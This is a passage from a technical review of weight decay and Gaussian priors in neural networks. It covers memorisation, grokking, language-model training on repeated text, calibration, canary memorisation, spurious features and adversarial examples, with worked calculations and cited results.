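A rough calculation shows why memorising random labels can lower the training loss even after an ordinary penalty is added. With ten random classes, a network that has learned nothing has a mean training loss of log 10, or about 2.3. Memorising every label removes almost all of this, so it lowers the penalised loss as long as (λ/2)‖w‖² stays below 2.3. With λ = 0.0005, this allows a weight vector of length up to 96. The CIFAR-10 network of Soudry and colleagues reached a length of only 27.5 after 4,000 epochs on the true labels. Random labels probably need larger weights, but the limit is well above 27.5. Batch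 normalisation loosens the constraint further, because scale-invariant weights can shrink without changing the fit.

Decay made a much bigger difference on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. In runs with no other explicit regularisation, it raised test accuracy from 59.80% to 67.18% and lowered training accuracy from 99.53% to 90.60%. The network fitted its training data less closely and predicted new data better, which is the classical effect of a penalty. However, when the labels were random, the network with decay still memorised 87.81% of the training set, or over 1.1 million labels, compared with 95.20% without decay.

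Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. Their results support this, but they only compared training with and without weight decay. A much stronger penalty might have prevented memorisation, but perhaps also kept the network from learning the true labels.

### Equal penalised loss, different test error

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, found that networks with the same penalised loss can differ in how well they predict. This is some evidence against the idea that the penalty helps by changing which weights minimise the loss. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 using minibatch gradient descent without momentum, so weight decay was exactly the L2 penalty. The runs used different learning rates for the first 250 epochs, then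 all switched to 0.001.

Runs with the same λ ended with the same training loss and weight norm, but those that started with a large learning rate had lower test error. Because their penalised losses were equal, these networks had equal posterior density, so the MAP criterion does not favour any of them.

The penalty still mattered, because all of these runs included it. D'Angelo and colleagues call its role loss stabilisation. Without weight decay, the cross-entropy on separable data goes to zero, along with the gradients and their random variation between minibatches. Decay stops the weights from growing, so at a high learning rate the training loss levels off above zero and the gradients keep varying between minibatches.

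For a two-class network that gives probability p to the correct label, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output has size 1 − p. When p rises from 0.9 to 0.999, it falls from 0.1 to 0.001, and the variance of the noise falls by a factor of 10,000.

D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that, because of this noise, the average of the weights over many steps approaches a point where the gradient of a different objective is zero:

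L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ησ²‖J(w)‖²

Here σ is the typical size of the loss derivative, and J(w) contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. The extra term favours networks whose outputs change little when the noise moves the weights. Weight decay strengthens this term indirectly by keeping σ from falling to zero.

Experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, tested the conjecture with many combinations of learning rate η and weight decay λ. Combinations with the same product ηλ had similar test errors, and the error was lowest at an intermediate value of ηλ. As ηλ increased, the noise grew and J shrank, as the conjecture predicts. These measurements used a running average of the weights.

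The evidence is weaker when the learning rate is lowered at the end of training, as is usual. D'Angelo and colleagues found the opposite of the prediction in this case: networks that had started with larger learning rates had the larger J. They suggest that lowering the rate changes the noise and therefore the objective. The experiments show clearly that the penalised loss alone does not determine the test error, but the proposed replacement is still a conjecture.

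### Language models trained in one pass

A language model that sees its training text only once has little chance to memorise it, so the training and test losses stay close. Weight decay can still help. D'Angelo and colleagues trained image networks on subsets of an enlarged CIFAR-10, ranging from 10,000 to 5 million images. They kept the total amount of training the same, so the networks saw the smallest subset 500 times and the largest once. Weight decay lowered the test error in both cases.

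In GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, trained on web text for 50,000 steps, the gap between training and validation loss was close to zero even without weight decay. Runs with λ = 0.1 or 0.3 had a higher training loss than runs without decay for much of training but ended with a lower one, whereas a conventional penalty should raise the training loss.

A standard bound for gradient descent on a linear problem helps explain this pattern. After t steps, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most about

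(1 − ημ)ᵗ‖w₀ − w*‖² + ηv

where w₀ is the starting point, w* the best solution, μ the smallest curvature and v the variance of the gradient noise. A larger learning rate shrinks the first term faster but makes the second term larger. Decay keeps the weights smaller, which raises the effective learning rate. Early in training the extra noise keeps the loss high. As the learning rate falls towards the end of the run, the noise fades and the faster progress becomes visible.

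To test this explanation, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a model without weight decay and adjusted its learning rate at every step to match the effective learning rate of a run with decay. For AdamW, they measured the effective learning rate as η/‖w‖, because AdamW's steps are roughly the same size regardless of the gradient's size. The loss followed the same curve as in the run with decay throughout training. This is strong evidence that decay affected the loss through the effective learning rate in one-pass training of this model.

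The match held only with 32-bit numbers. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format that speeds up training, the model without weight decay diverged. In separate bfloat16 experiments on longer passages with a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without decay diverged late in training, while decay kept training stable. Rounding is a plausible cause. Just above 1, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing. Near 0.1 they are only 0.0005 apart, so the same update does change the weight.

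D'Angelo and colleagues state in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but soften this to "seldom valuable" in their conclusion. They acknowledge that they ran no truly large-scale experiments. Their language model experiments covered one-pass training, where there is almost no overfitting to prevent.

### Repeating a small amount of text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied the opposite case, in which computing power is plentiful but text is scarce. The researchers trained language models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters for many epochs on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text.

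With the usual λ of 0.1, these models overfitted. As the number of epochs grew, the training loss kept falling but the validation loss eventually rose. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even with the learning rate and number of epochs tuned for each size. The best validation loss was 3.75.

Kim and colleagues then tuned the decay as well. From each combination of decay, learning rate and epochs, they moved to a neighbouring one if it gave a lower validation loss, and stopped when no single change helped. The best settings were:

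| Parameters | Weight decay λ | Peak learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |

The validation loss now fell steadily with model size, much as test error did in Nakkiran and colleagues' image networks when they tuned the penalty at each width. It closely followed the formula 3.43 + 0.05/n^1.02, where n is the number of parameters in billions. This gives 3.60 for 300 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. When every model used the smallest model's decay of 0.8, some larger models again did worse than smaller ones.

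The limit of 3.43 is extrapolated from four model sizes, but the improvement does not depend on that extrapolation. The 1.4-billion-parameter model alone matched what the usual recipe would achieve with about 2.09 times as much text. Accuracy also improved with model size on three multiple-choice benchmarks, which Kim and colleagues did not look at until they had chosen their methods.

Averaging several models lowered the estimated limit of the loss further. It was 3.27 for an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models with different starting weights and data orders, compared with 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. Enlarging the ensemble's members as well lowered the estimate to 3.17. The best ensembles usually used half the weight decay and twice the epochs of the best single model. Each member overfitted more, but averaging cancelled some of the resulting errors.

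The best weight decay, λ, fell as the amount of original text increased and rose with model size, staying near 0.8 when the ratio of parameters to tokens was fixed. When Kim and colleagues trained new 300-million-parameter models on the 200 million tokens mixed with a large amount of text generated by earlier models, the best λ was again 0.1. This fits the idea that strong decay compensates for too little varied data.

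Strong weight decay did not help when an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Pulling weights towards zero is harder to justify when they are already useful, but the experiment does not show that this was the reason.

### The cost of stronger decay

Kim and colleagues changed the learning rate and number of epochs together with the decay, so their best runs do not isolate the effect of the decay. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the learning rate fixed at 0.0002 and compared several values of λ. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs.

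To measure overfitting, they added a term to a standard formula for the loss of a language model:

loss = E + A/n^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × n/U

Here n is the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens, and R the number of epochs after the first. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. The next two terms are the loss added by too small a model and by too little training. The last term is the loss added by repetition. It grows with model size and shrinks with more unique text. The coefficient P measures how badly a given training method overfits.

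| λ | Loss floor E | Overfitting coefficient P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.0231 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 0.0129 |
| 1.0 | 2.05 | 0.0071 |
| 3.0 | 2.79 | 0.0008 |

Raising the weight decay λ from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the overfitting coefficient by about 70%, while switching to a more heavily filtered set of web pages changed it by only 5%. But stronger decay raised the loss floor, and with the best model size for each compute budget, λ = 1.0 always gave a higher loss than λ = 0.1 after a single epoch.

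A more flexible version of the formula, with exponents on R, n and U, fitted the results even better. For a model with 250 million parameters, it gives these validation losses:

| Epochs | 100 million tokens, λ = 0.1 | 100 million tokens, λ = 1.0 | 400 million tokens, λ = 0.1 | 400 million tokens, λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 | 4.38 | 3.54 | 3.56 |
| 4 | 3.60 | 3.59 | 3.09 | 3.16 |
| 8 | 3.52 | 3.43 | 3.00 | 3.06 |
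| 16 | 3.95 | 3.51 | 3.08 | 3.02 |

With 100 million tokens, strong decay gives a clearly lower loss than the usual setting of λ = 0.1 from eight epochs on. With 400 million, it takes 16 epochs to give a lower loss than the usual setting, and that loss is still slightly above the lowest that λ = 0.1 reaches, which occurs after eight epochs.

Lovelace and colleagues also calculated how much computation makes strong decay worthwhile when the model size and number of epochs are optimised for each λ. With 250 million unique tokens, λ = 1.0 begins to outperform λ = 0.1 at about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, roughly enough to train a 350-million-parameter model for six epochs. With 500 million unique tokens, it does so at about 10¹⁹ operations.

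New runs tested these predictions by measuring perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss per token. With 250 million tokens, strong decay was already slightly better than the usual decay near the predicted crossover (22.93 against 23.38), and at 10¹⁹ operations it reached 20.34 against 23.13. With 500 million tokens, the usual decay was slightly better at 10¹⁹ operations (18.52 against 18.75), but strong decay was better at three times that budget (16.63 against 18.16). The predictions were therefore accurate to within a small margin, though all these models are far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

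The same dependence on repetition appears in diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that weight decay helped little in one epoch but was useful in long runs that repeated the data many times. It also kept the weights small enough for stable bfloat16 training.

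Diffusion models can tolerate many more repetitions of the data, probably in part because each pass hides different words and so works like data augmentation. Ni and colleagues estimate, from a fit to more than 20,000 runs, that a 400-million-parameter model can train for about 175 epochs on 100 million tokens before its validation loss rises, though they caution that the fit tends to overestimate this number. A sensible weight decay for repeated data therefore depends on the training task as well as on the amounts of text and computation.

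### Do the results conflict?

The language model studies of one-pass training are compatible, since an intermediate weight decay may well be best. D'Angelo and colleagues found that moderate decay gave a slightly lower loss than none, and Lovelace and colleagues found that a decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1.

The claim by D'Angelo and colleagues that decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser is harder to assess on repeated data. It is wrong if it means that decay does not reduce overfitting, since Kim and colleagues and Lovelace and colleagues both measured a large reduction. But D'Angelo and colleagues also found that decay improved generalisation in image networks trained on repeated data, and their claim is about the cause of that improvement, which they attribute to training noise rather than to the smaller weights themselves.

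The repeated-text experiments do not establish the cause. Lovelace and colleagues held the learning rate η fixed. But in the equilibrium that weights approach under AdamW, the angle they turn per step is proportional to √(ηλ), so a tenfold increase in λ makes them turn about three times as far.

The change in Kim and colleagues' runs was larger. Wang and Aitchison showed that AdamW's weights are a moving average of past updates that reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps. One pass over 200 million tokens took roughly 760 steps. With the best settings, the average covers about a quarter to half of one pass at the peak learning rate. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, it covers 13 passes, longer than the largest models were trained. Strong decay therefore made the effect of old updates fade faster, as well as pulling the weights more strongly towards zero.

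A direct test would repeat D'Angelo and colleagues' matching experiment on scarce text by training without decay, but adjusting the learning rate to reproduce the effective learning rate of a run with λ = 3.2. If the model overfitted more than that run, limiting the size of the weights would matter in itself. Otherwise, the benefit would come from the training process. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Lovelace and colleagues report such a test. The ImageNet result, where decay lowered training accuracy and raised test accuracy, is a reason to take seriously the possibility that limiting the size of the weights matters in itself.

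These large values of λ also show why AdamW's decay should not be read as a literal prior variance. For 200 million tokens and λ = 3.2, the MAP formula gives a prior standard deviation of about 0.00004, and a network with weights of that size would compute almost nothing.

### Grokking

In the experiments so far, more training on the same data eventually stopped helping or raised the test loss. On small arithmetic tasks, however, a network can memorise its training examples and learn the general rule only much later. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit (modulo 97, 60 + 50 is 13). They trained on part of the table of all possible answers and tested on the rest.

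A network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 reached almost perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved for about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Of the methods Power and colleagues tried, weight decay was especially effective, more than halving the number of training examples needed compared with most of the others. Pulling the weights towards their starting values also helped, but less than pulling them towards zero. The researchers concluded that a preference for weights near zero explains only part of the benefit.

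In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied how a small transformer learned addition modulo 113. The trained network represented numbers as angles on circles and used trigonometric identities to add them. This mechanism developed gradually, but test accuracy stayed poor at first because memorised answers still affected the output. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and test loss fell sharply.

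The delay depends on how quickly decay shrinks the weights. Once the training loss is near zero, the gradients are small, and decay halves a weight that is unnecessary for the fit in about 0.69/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001, that is about 690 steps for λ = 1 and 69,000 for λ = 0.01.

Varma and colleagues explained in 2023 why a network can come to use the general rule instead of memorising. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, but the rule does not need larger weights as examples are added, so above some size of training set the rule has the smaller penalty. They predicted that a network that has learned the rule would return to memorising if training continued on a small enough part of the data, and their experiments confirmed this. Much as the Gaussian prior suggests, the penalty here favours the solution that fits the data with smaller weights.

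But grokking can also happen without weight decay. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues produced it with plain gradient descent on a regression task. In their account, the network first behaves like a linear model with fixed features, which can fit the training set but can't learn the underlying rule, and only later learns better features. They attribute the delay to slow feature learning rather than to gradually shrinking weights.

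Prieto and colleagues (2025) suggest another reason why weight decay often seems necessary. Without it, a classifier that has memorised its training set keeps increasing its outputs, which makes its predictions more confident. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct output of a two-class softmax exceeds the other by about 17, the computed probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient becomes zero. Learning then stops before the network generalises. When Prieto and colleagues changed the softmax calculation to avoid this rounding, networks generalised without weight decay.

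## Failures the prior leaves in place

A Gaussian prior keeps the weights finite, but a network can still make near-certain predictions on inputs far from its training data, memorise a rare string, or rely on a feature that later stops predicting the label. The prior's effect on calibration varies between networks, and if the noise variance is not fixed, the posterior density can still be infinite. Most remedies change the data, the training objective or how the model makes predictions.

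### Confidence far from the training data

A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each one. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. An input that moves outwards from the origin in a straight line therefore eventually stays in one region. From then on, the output for each class changes linearly with distance. The gap between the output with the largest slope and the others grows without limit, so the softmax probability of that class tends to 1.

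Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that these networks become highly confident far from the data in almost every direction. The proof requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any of the network's linear regions. A network with all its weights at zero violates this condition, but an ordinary trained network is very unlikely to.

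A Gaussian prior makes the slopes smaller but does not change the limit. Suppose the gap between two class outputs grows by 1 per unit of distance. Confidence reaches 99.9% when the gap is about 6.9, which happens at a distance of about 6.9. Halving every weight in a three-layer network without biases divides the slope by eight, which increases that distance to about 55.

Hein and colleagues used weight decay of 0.0005 in all their networks because it was known to reduce overconfidence. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of house-number photos. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, but after the researchers moved the values back into it, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7%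 of the images.

The problem also occurs with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that flattens out on one side. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the outputs of a GELU network still diverged in both directions. The problem can also arise with inputs that are not extremely unusual. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026), predictions reached their limiting behaviour at practical time horizons, such as a few years beyond the observed data.

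One remedy for overconfidence far from the data is to average predictions over many weight vectors. Each vector gives a near-certain prediction there, but different vectors may predict different classes. Suppose a classifier has a single weight whose posterior is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. With the MAP estimate of 1, the classifier's confidence tends to 100% as the input grows. The averaged prediction tends to 84%, the posterior probability that the weight is positive.

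Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, extended this argument to deep networks with two classes. If only the last layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ, the averaged probability of the positive class is approximately 1/(1 + e^−z), where

z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

and φ contains the outputs of the layer before. Far from the data, φ grows in proportion to distance. The numerator and denominator then grow at the same rate, so z levels off. The sign of z is the same as that of μᵀφ, so averaging does not change the predicted class.

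Kristiadi and colleagues tested this on pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, with noise images scaled up 100 times:

| Training data (two classes) | MAP confidence on noise | Averaged confidence on noise | MAP confidence on test images | Averaged confidence on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 67.5% | 99.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.9% | 50.6% | 96.3% | 76.4% |
| SVHN | 98.8% | 51.2% | 99.4% | 80.7% |

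Averaging predictions over the posterior made them much less certain about noise, but also about ordinary test images. The result depends on the prior variance, which Kristiadi and colleagues chose partly by rewarding low confidence on noise. With the trained weights held fixed, a wider prior widens the posterior and lowers the averaged confidence. In MAP estimation, a wider prior usually raises confidence because it allows larger weights.

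The theorem covers only two classes, and averaging over the last layer's weights did not always help with more than two. On ten-class MNIST, confidence on noise scaled up 2,000 times was still 99.9% after last-layer averaging. Averaging over the weights in all layers, with a more detailed approximation of the posterior, reduced it to 55.6%.

Training on noise also helps. Hein and colleagues generated noise images, searched near each one for the version that made the network most confident, and trained the network to give every class equal probability on that version. On CIFAR-10, this reduced mean confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and test error did not rise. Confidence on images from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training data, stayed at 76.4%. The theorem still applies to these networks, although the median scaling factor needed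 for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

A different architecture can keep confidence from approaching 100% far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds only to inputs near a stored point, so far from all of these points the outputs go to zero and the class probabilities become equal. Another option is to keep the ReLU layers and estimate the density of their outputs on the training data. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, relies on a result that this estimated density goes to zero far from the data under mild conditions. A low density can then be used to flag predictions that have little evidence behind them.

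### Calibration near the training data

Poor calibration on familiar inputs is a separate problem. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. A model that is right 80% of the time but assigns 90% confidence to every prediction has an ECE of 0.10.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of weight decay. Calibration kept improving as they increased the decay well past the value that gave the best accuracy. Choosing the decay strength λ by accuracy would therefore have left the network more overconfident than necessary. In another CIFAR-100 run, the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by test loss, while its test error fell from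 29% to 27%.

More weight decay tends to make predictions less confident, which improves calibration only if they are overconfident. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) studies graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them and are often underconfident. Reducing weight decay in the final layer moved the classes further apart and improved calibration. Changing the decay in every layer was much less effective and often reduced accuracy. This fits the earlier point that the output layer usually has no normalisation after it, so the size of its weights directly affects confidence.

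Newer image classifiers may also be underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older ones on ImageNet, and found the newer models more accurate but systematically underconfident. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) had earlier found that the calibration of some then-recent model families worsened only slowly as test images became less like the training images.

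The newer models differed in architecture, pretraining and regularisation, so the comparison does not show how much weight decay contributed. But it does mean Guo and colleagues' finding is not a reason to increase decay in every current model. Results also varied by subject, and on four medical image datasets convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

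Temperature scaling can fix poor calibration with less compute than retraining with another λ. It divides all the class outputs by one number T, chosen to maximise the likelihood of held-out data, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. With two classes and an output gap of 4, confidence is 98.2%. Setting T = 2 lowers it to 88.1%, while T = 0.5 raises it to 99.97%. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016.

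Temperature scaling works only if the held-out data resemble the inputs the model will later receive. An underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, which sharpens its predictions. On blurred or otherwise corrupted images, accuracy falls faster than confidence, so the sharpened predictions can become overconfident. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.034 at the highest level of corruption. Temperature scaling also cannot fix overconfidence far from the data, because dividing the outputs by a constant only changes their slope.

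### Memorised rare strings

A network can memorise a single unusual example with only a small increase in the penalty. Suppose a training text contains a random nine-digit number. A model that has not memorised it gives each digit a probability of about one in ten, for a total loss of 9 ln 10, or 20.7. Memorising the number removes nearly all of this loss. The Gaussian prior adds a penalty of ‖w‖²/(2τ²) to the loss, so memorising the number lowers the MAP objective if it increases ‖w‖² by less than about 41τ², which is about 1.7 for τ = 0.2.

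Whether a network can stay under this limit depends on how sensitive the number's log-probability is to the weights. If the gradient of that log-probability has length 50, moving the weights about 0.41 in its direction would be enough, to a first approximation. If the change is perpendicular to the current weights, it adds only 0.17 to ‖w‖². This comparison doesn't depend on the number of other training examples, so under a fixed prior, adding data doesn't by itself increase the penalty for memorising a rare string, though it may make other uses of the same weights more valuable.

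Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, tested whether regularisation prevents this. They inserted random numbers, which they called canaries, into the training text of small language models. They then ranked all possible numbers by the probability the model gave them. Their measure, exposure, is

log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

With a billion candidates, exposure is about 30 if the canary ranks first and 1 if its rank is in the middle.

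In one test, the researchers used only 5% of a standard text collection so that the model would overfit. An L2 penalty lowered the validation loss but had no effect on the canary's exposure. Dropout did not significantly reduce exposure at rates that preserved accuracy, and the canary could still be extracted after every weight was rounded to one of 256 values. Without regularisation, exposure was highest at epoch 10, when the test loss was lowest, so stopping training there would not have prevented memorisation.

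Differentially private training did work. It limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise, so that no single example can have much influence on the weights. With the smallest amount of noise, exposure fell from 31.0 to 2.8 and test loss rose from 1.17 to 1.26, but that was far too little noise to give a meaningful formal guarantee. With enough noise for a strong guarantee, exposure fell to 1.1 but test loss rose to 1.69. Removing private data before training is also sensible, but Carlini and colleagues found that automatic filters missed some secrets.

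Memorisation also depends on how often a string appears in the training data. Carlini and colleagues tested an email-completion model that Google trained on billions of word sequences. It showed no sign of memorising canaries that made up about one in a billion sequences. Even after 10,000 insertions, a canary's exposure reached only about 10, too low to extract it.

Weight decay affects how quickly larger language models forget old examples. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt and colleagues (2024) trained a model on benchmark questions repeated 144 times, then continued training on other text with four values of λ. The model forgot the questions faster with stronger decay. Han and colleagues found that the gap between training and validation loss in a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model shrank steadily as they increased decay. Because this gap is an average, the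 model could still have memorised a few strings.

The questions faded faster than the shrinkage factor (1 − ηλ)ᵗ alone would predict, and forgetting also occurred without weight decay, so new gradient updates must have overwritten some of what the model had learned. This overwriting does little to prevent memorisation of examples seen near the end of training. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that during fine-tuning, rare canaries seen very late could be memorised more strongly than much more frequent ones seen earlier. Adding other canaries could also greatly increase memorisation, so a low risk measured in one test may not hold in another.

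Another possible remedy is to remove memorised strings after training. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) traced memorised sequences in the Pythia models and found that the lower layers were the most involved. They could remove memorisation from the final model by changing a small set of highly influential parameters. An L2 penalty cannot target these parameters because it penalises weights only by their size, whether or not they store memorised strings.

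### Spurious features

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. For example, a classifier may recognise water birds by the water behind them. The Gaussian prior favours features that can produce the right output with small weights, whether or not they are causal.

For example, a linear regression might predict a target y, either +1 or −1, from two inputs. The first input always equals y. The second equals 3y in 95% of training examples and −3y in the rest. Without a penalty, the best fit uses only the first input and is always right. The table shows how the fit changes as λ grows, with half the mean squared error as the loss. The last two columns give the output for an example with y = 1.

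| λ | First weight | Second weight | Output when the second input is 3 | Output when the second input is −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.85 | −0.42 |

The second input is three times as large, so a small weight on it reduces the error more. Above λ ≈ 0.24, the penalised model gets every exception wrong but is still right on 95% of the training data. In this example, the penalty causes the reliance on the spurious feature.

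Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, observed a similar effect in 50-layer residual networks. Their Waterbirds data set places photographed birds on new backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show water birds on land. They also trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which blond men are rare. They compared ordinary training with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. They then raised the L2 penalty to 10,000 times its standard value for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA.

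| Training objective | L2 penalty | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Average loss | Strong | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Worst-group loss | Standard | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group loss | Strong | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

With the standard penalty, the networks fitted almost every training image, so the training loss was close to zero for every group and changing the objective could have little effect. The strong penalty prevented a perfect fit. Ordinary training then lost accuracy on the smallest group, where errors barely affected the average loss. Group DRO kept that group's training accuracy high, and its test accuracy was also high because the strong penalty had narrowed the gap between the two.

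On CelebA, ordinary training with the strong penalty had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy, so an engineer who looked only at the average would have preferred it. Group DRO requires someone to identify the relevant groups and label the training data accordingly. A stronger penalty does not always improve its results, either. When a BERT model was trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, a stronger L2 penalty did not help, but early stopping did. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% under group DRO and 66.0% under ordinary training.

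The optimiser can also change which features the penalty favours. Ortega (2026), in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, trained small networks to separate handwritten zeros from ones and twos. Extra inputs carried a shortcut that agreed with the label 95% of the time. It occupied either 4 or 196 inputs but had the same total length in both cases. The table gives test accuracy with the shortcut reversed, at equal training loss:

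| Training method | Shortcut on 4 inputs | Shortcut on 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Minibatch gradient descent with L2 | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| Adam with L2 | 46.4% | 50.6% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% |

A Gaussian prior with equal variances is the same in every direction, so under gradient descent it doesn't matter how the shortcut is spread across the inputs. AdamW tends to limit each weight separately. If every weight must lie between −B and B, a unit's response to the shortcut can reach 2B when the shortcut occupies 4 inputs and 14B when it occupies 196. Replacing AdamW with gradient descent under such a limit gave nearly the same results, which supports this explanation. The experiment used one simple task and 64 hidden units, and the effect weakened when the shortcut was much stronger or less reliable.

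Weight decay can also be associated with less reliance on spurious features. In one experiment in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), several methods that use masks to mark irrelevant parts of an image performed about equally well however many masks they had, provided they used weight decay. Weight decay could reduce reliance on a spurious feature if that feature needs larger weights than the causal one. *Elastic Representation* (2025) reports that penalising the features a network computes gives better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA than ordinary weight decay, with little loss of average accuracy.

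### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes the model wrong. Small weights do not rule out adversarial examples. Suppose a linear model has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01. The squared length of its weight vector is only 1, but raising every input by 0.01 changes the output by 1. The weight-decayed networks of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of at least 99.9% on adversarial examples.

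A small change to the input can alter even a confident prediction. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) constructs a classifier with a large margin and a very low loss at one point, although its output changes arbitrarily fast nearby. Adversarial training, which includes altered inputs in the training data, helps more directly. It commonly makes models more robust but can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). For some networks, one can prove that no change below a given size alters the prediction, but exact proofs are computationally hard.

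### A noise variance with no prior

A prior on the weights also cannot repair a likelihood that has no upper limit. Consider a regression network with one noise variance σ², estimated together with the weights. If the weights have a Gaussian prior and σ has none, the logarithm of the posterior density is, apart from a constant,

−N log σ − Σᵢ rᵢ²/(2σ²) − ‖w‖²/(2τ²)

where rᵢ is the error on training example i. Now choose any weights that fit every example exactly. The second term is zero and the third is a fixed, finite number. As σ goes to zero, the first term goes to infinity, and so does the posterior density.

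Narrowing the prior only means that σ must shrink further before this happens. If there are 100 examples and the prior lowers the log density of the interpolating weights by 1,000, shrinking σ by a factor of about 22,000 makes up for it. In the earlier ridge calculation, the strength of the penalty relative to the squared error was σ²/τ². This ratio also goes to zero as σ does, so the penalty no longer keeps the network from fitting the noise.

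A Gaussian prior on the log-variance s = log σ² gives the density an upper limit. If this prior has mean m and variance v², the terms that depend on s for an exact fit are

−(N/2)s − (s − m)²/(2v²)

As s goes to minus infinity, the first term grows linearly but the second falls quadratically, so their sum has a maximum at s = m − Nv²/2. Training errors and the prior on the weights can only lower the density further, so the density is bounded for every choice of weights.

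A bounded density can still peak at an absurd value. With m = 0, v = 1 and 100 examples, the best variance for an exact fit is e^−50, or about 2 × 10⁻²². With v = 0.1 it is 0.61, but only because a prior that narrow almost fixes the variance in advance. An inverse gamma prior, whose density falls very quickly as the variance approaches zero, gives a less extreme result. With both of its parameters set to 1, the best variance for the same fit is 1/52, or about 0.019, but this also shrinks towards zero as N grows.

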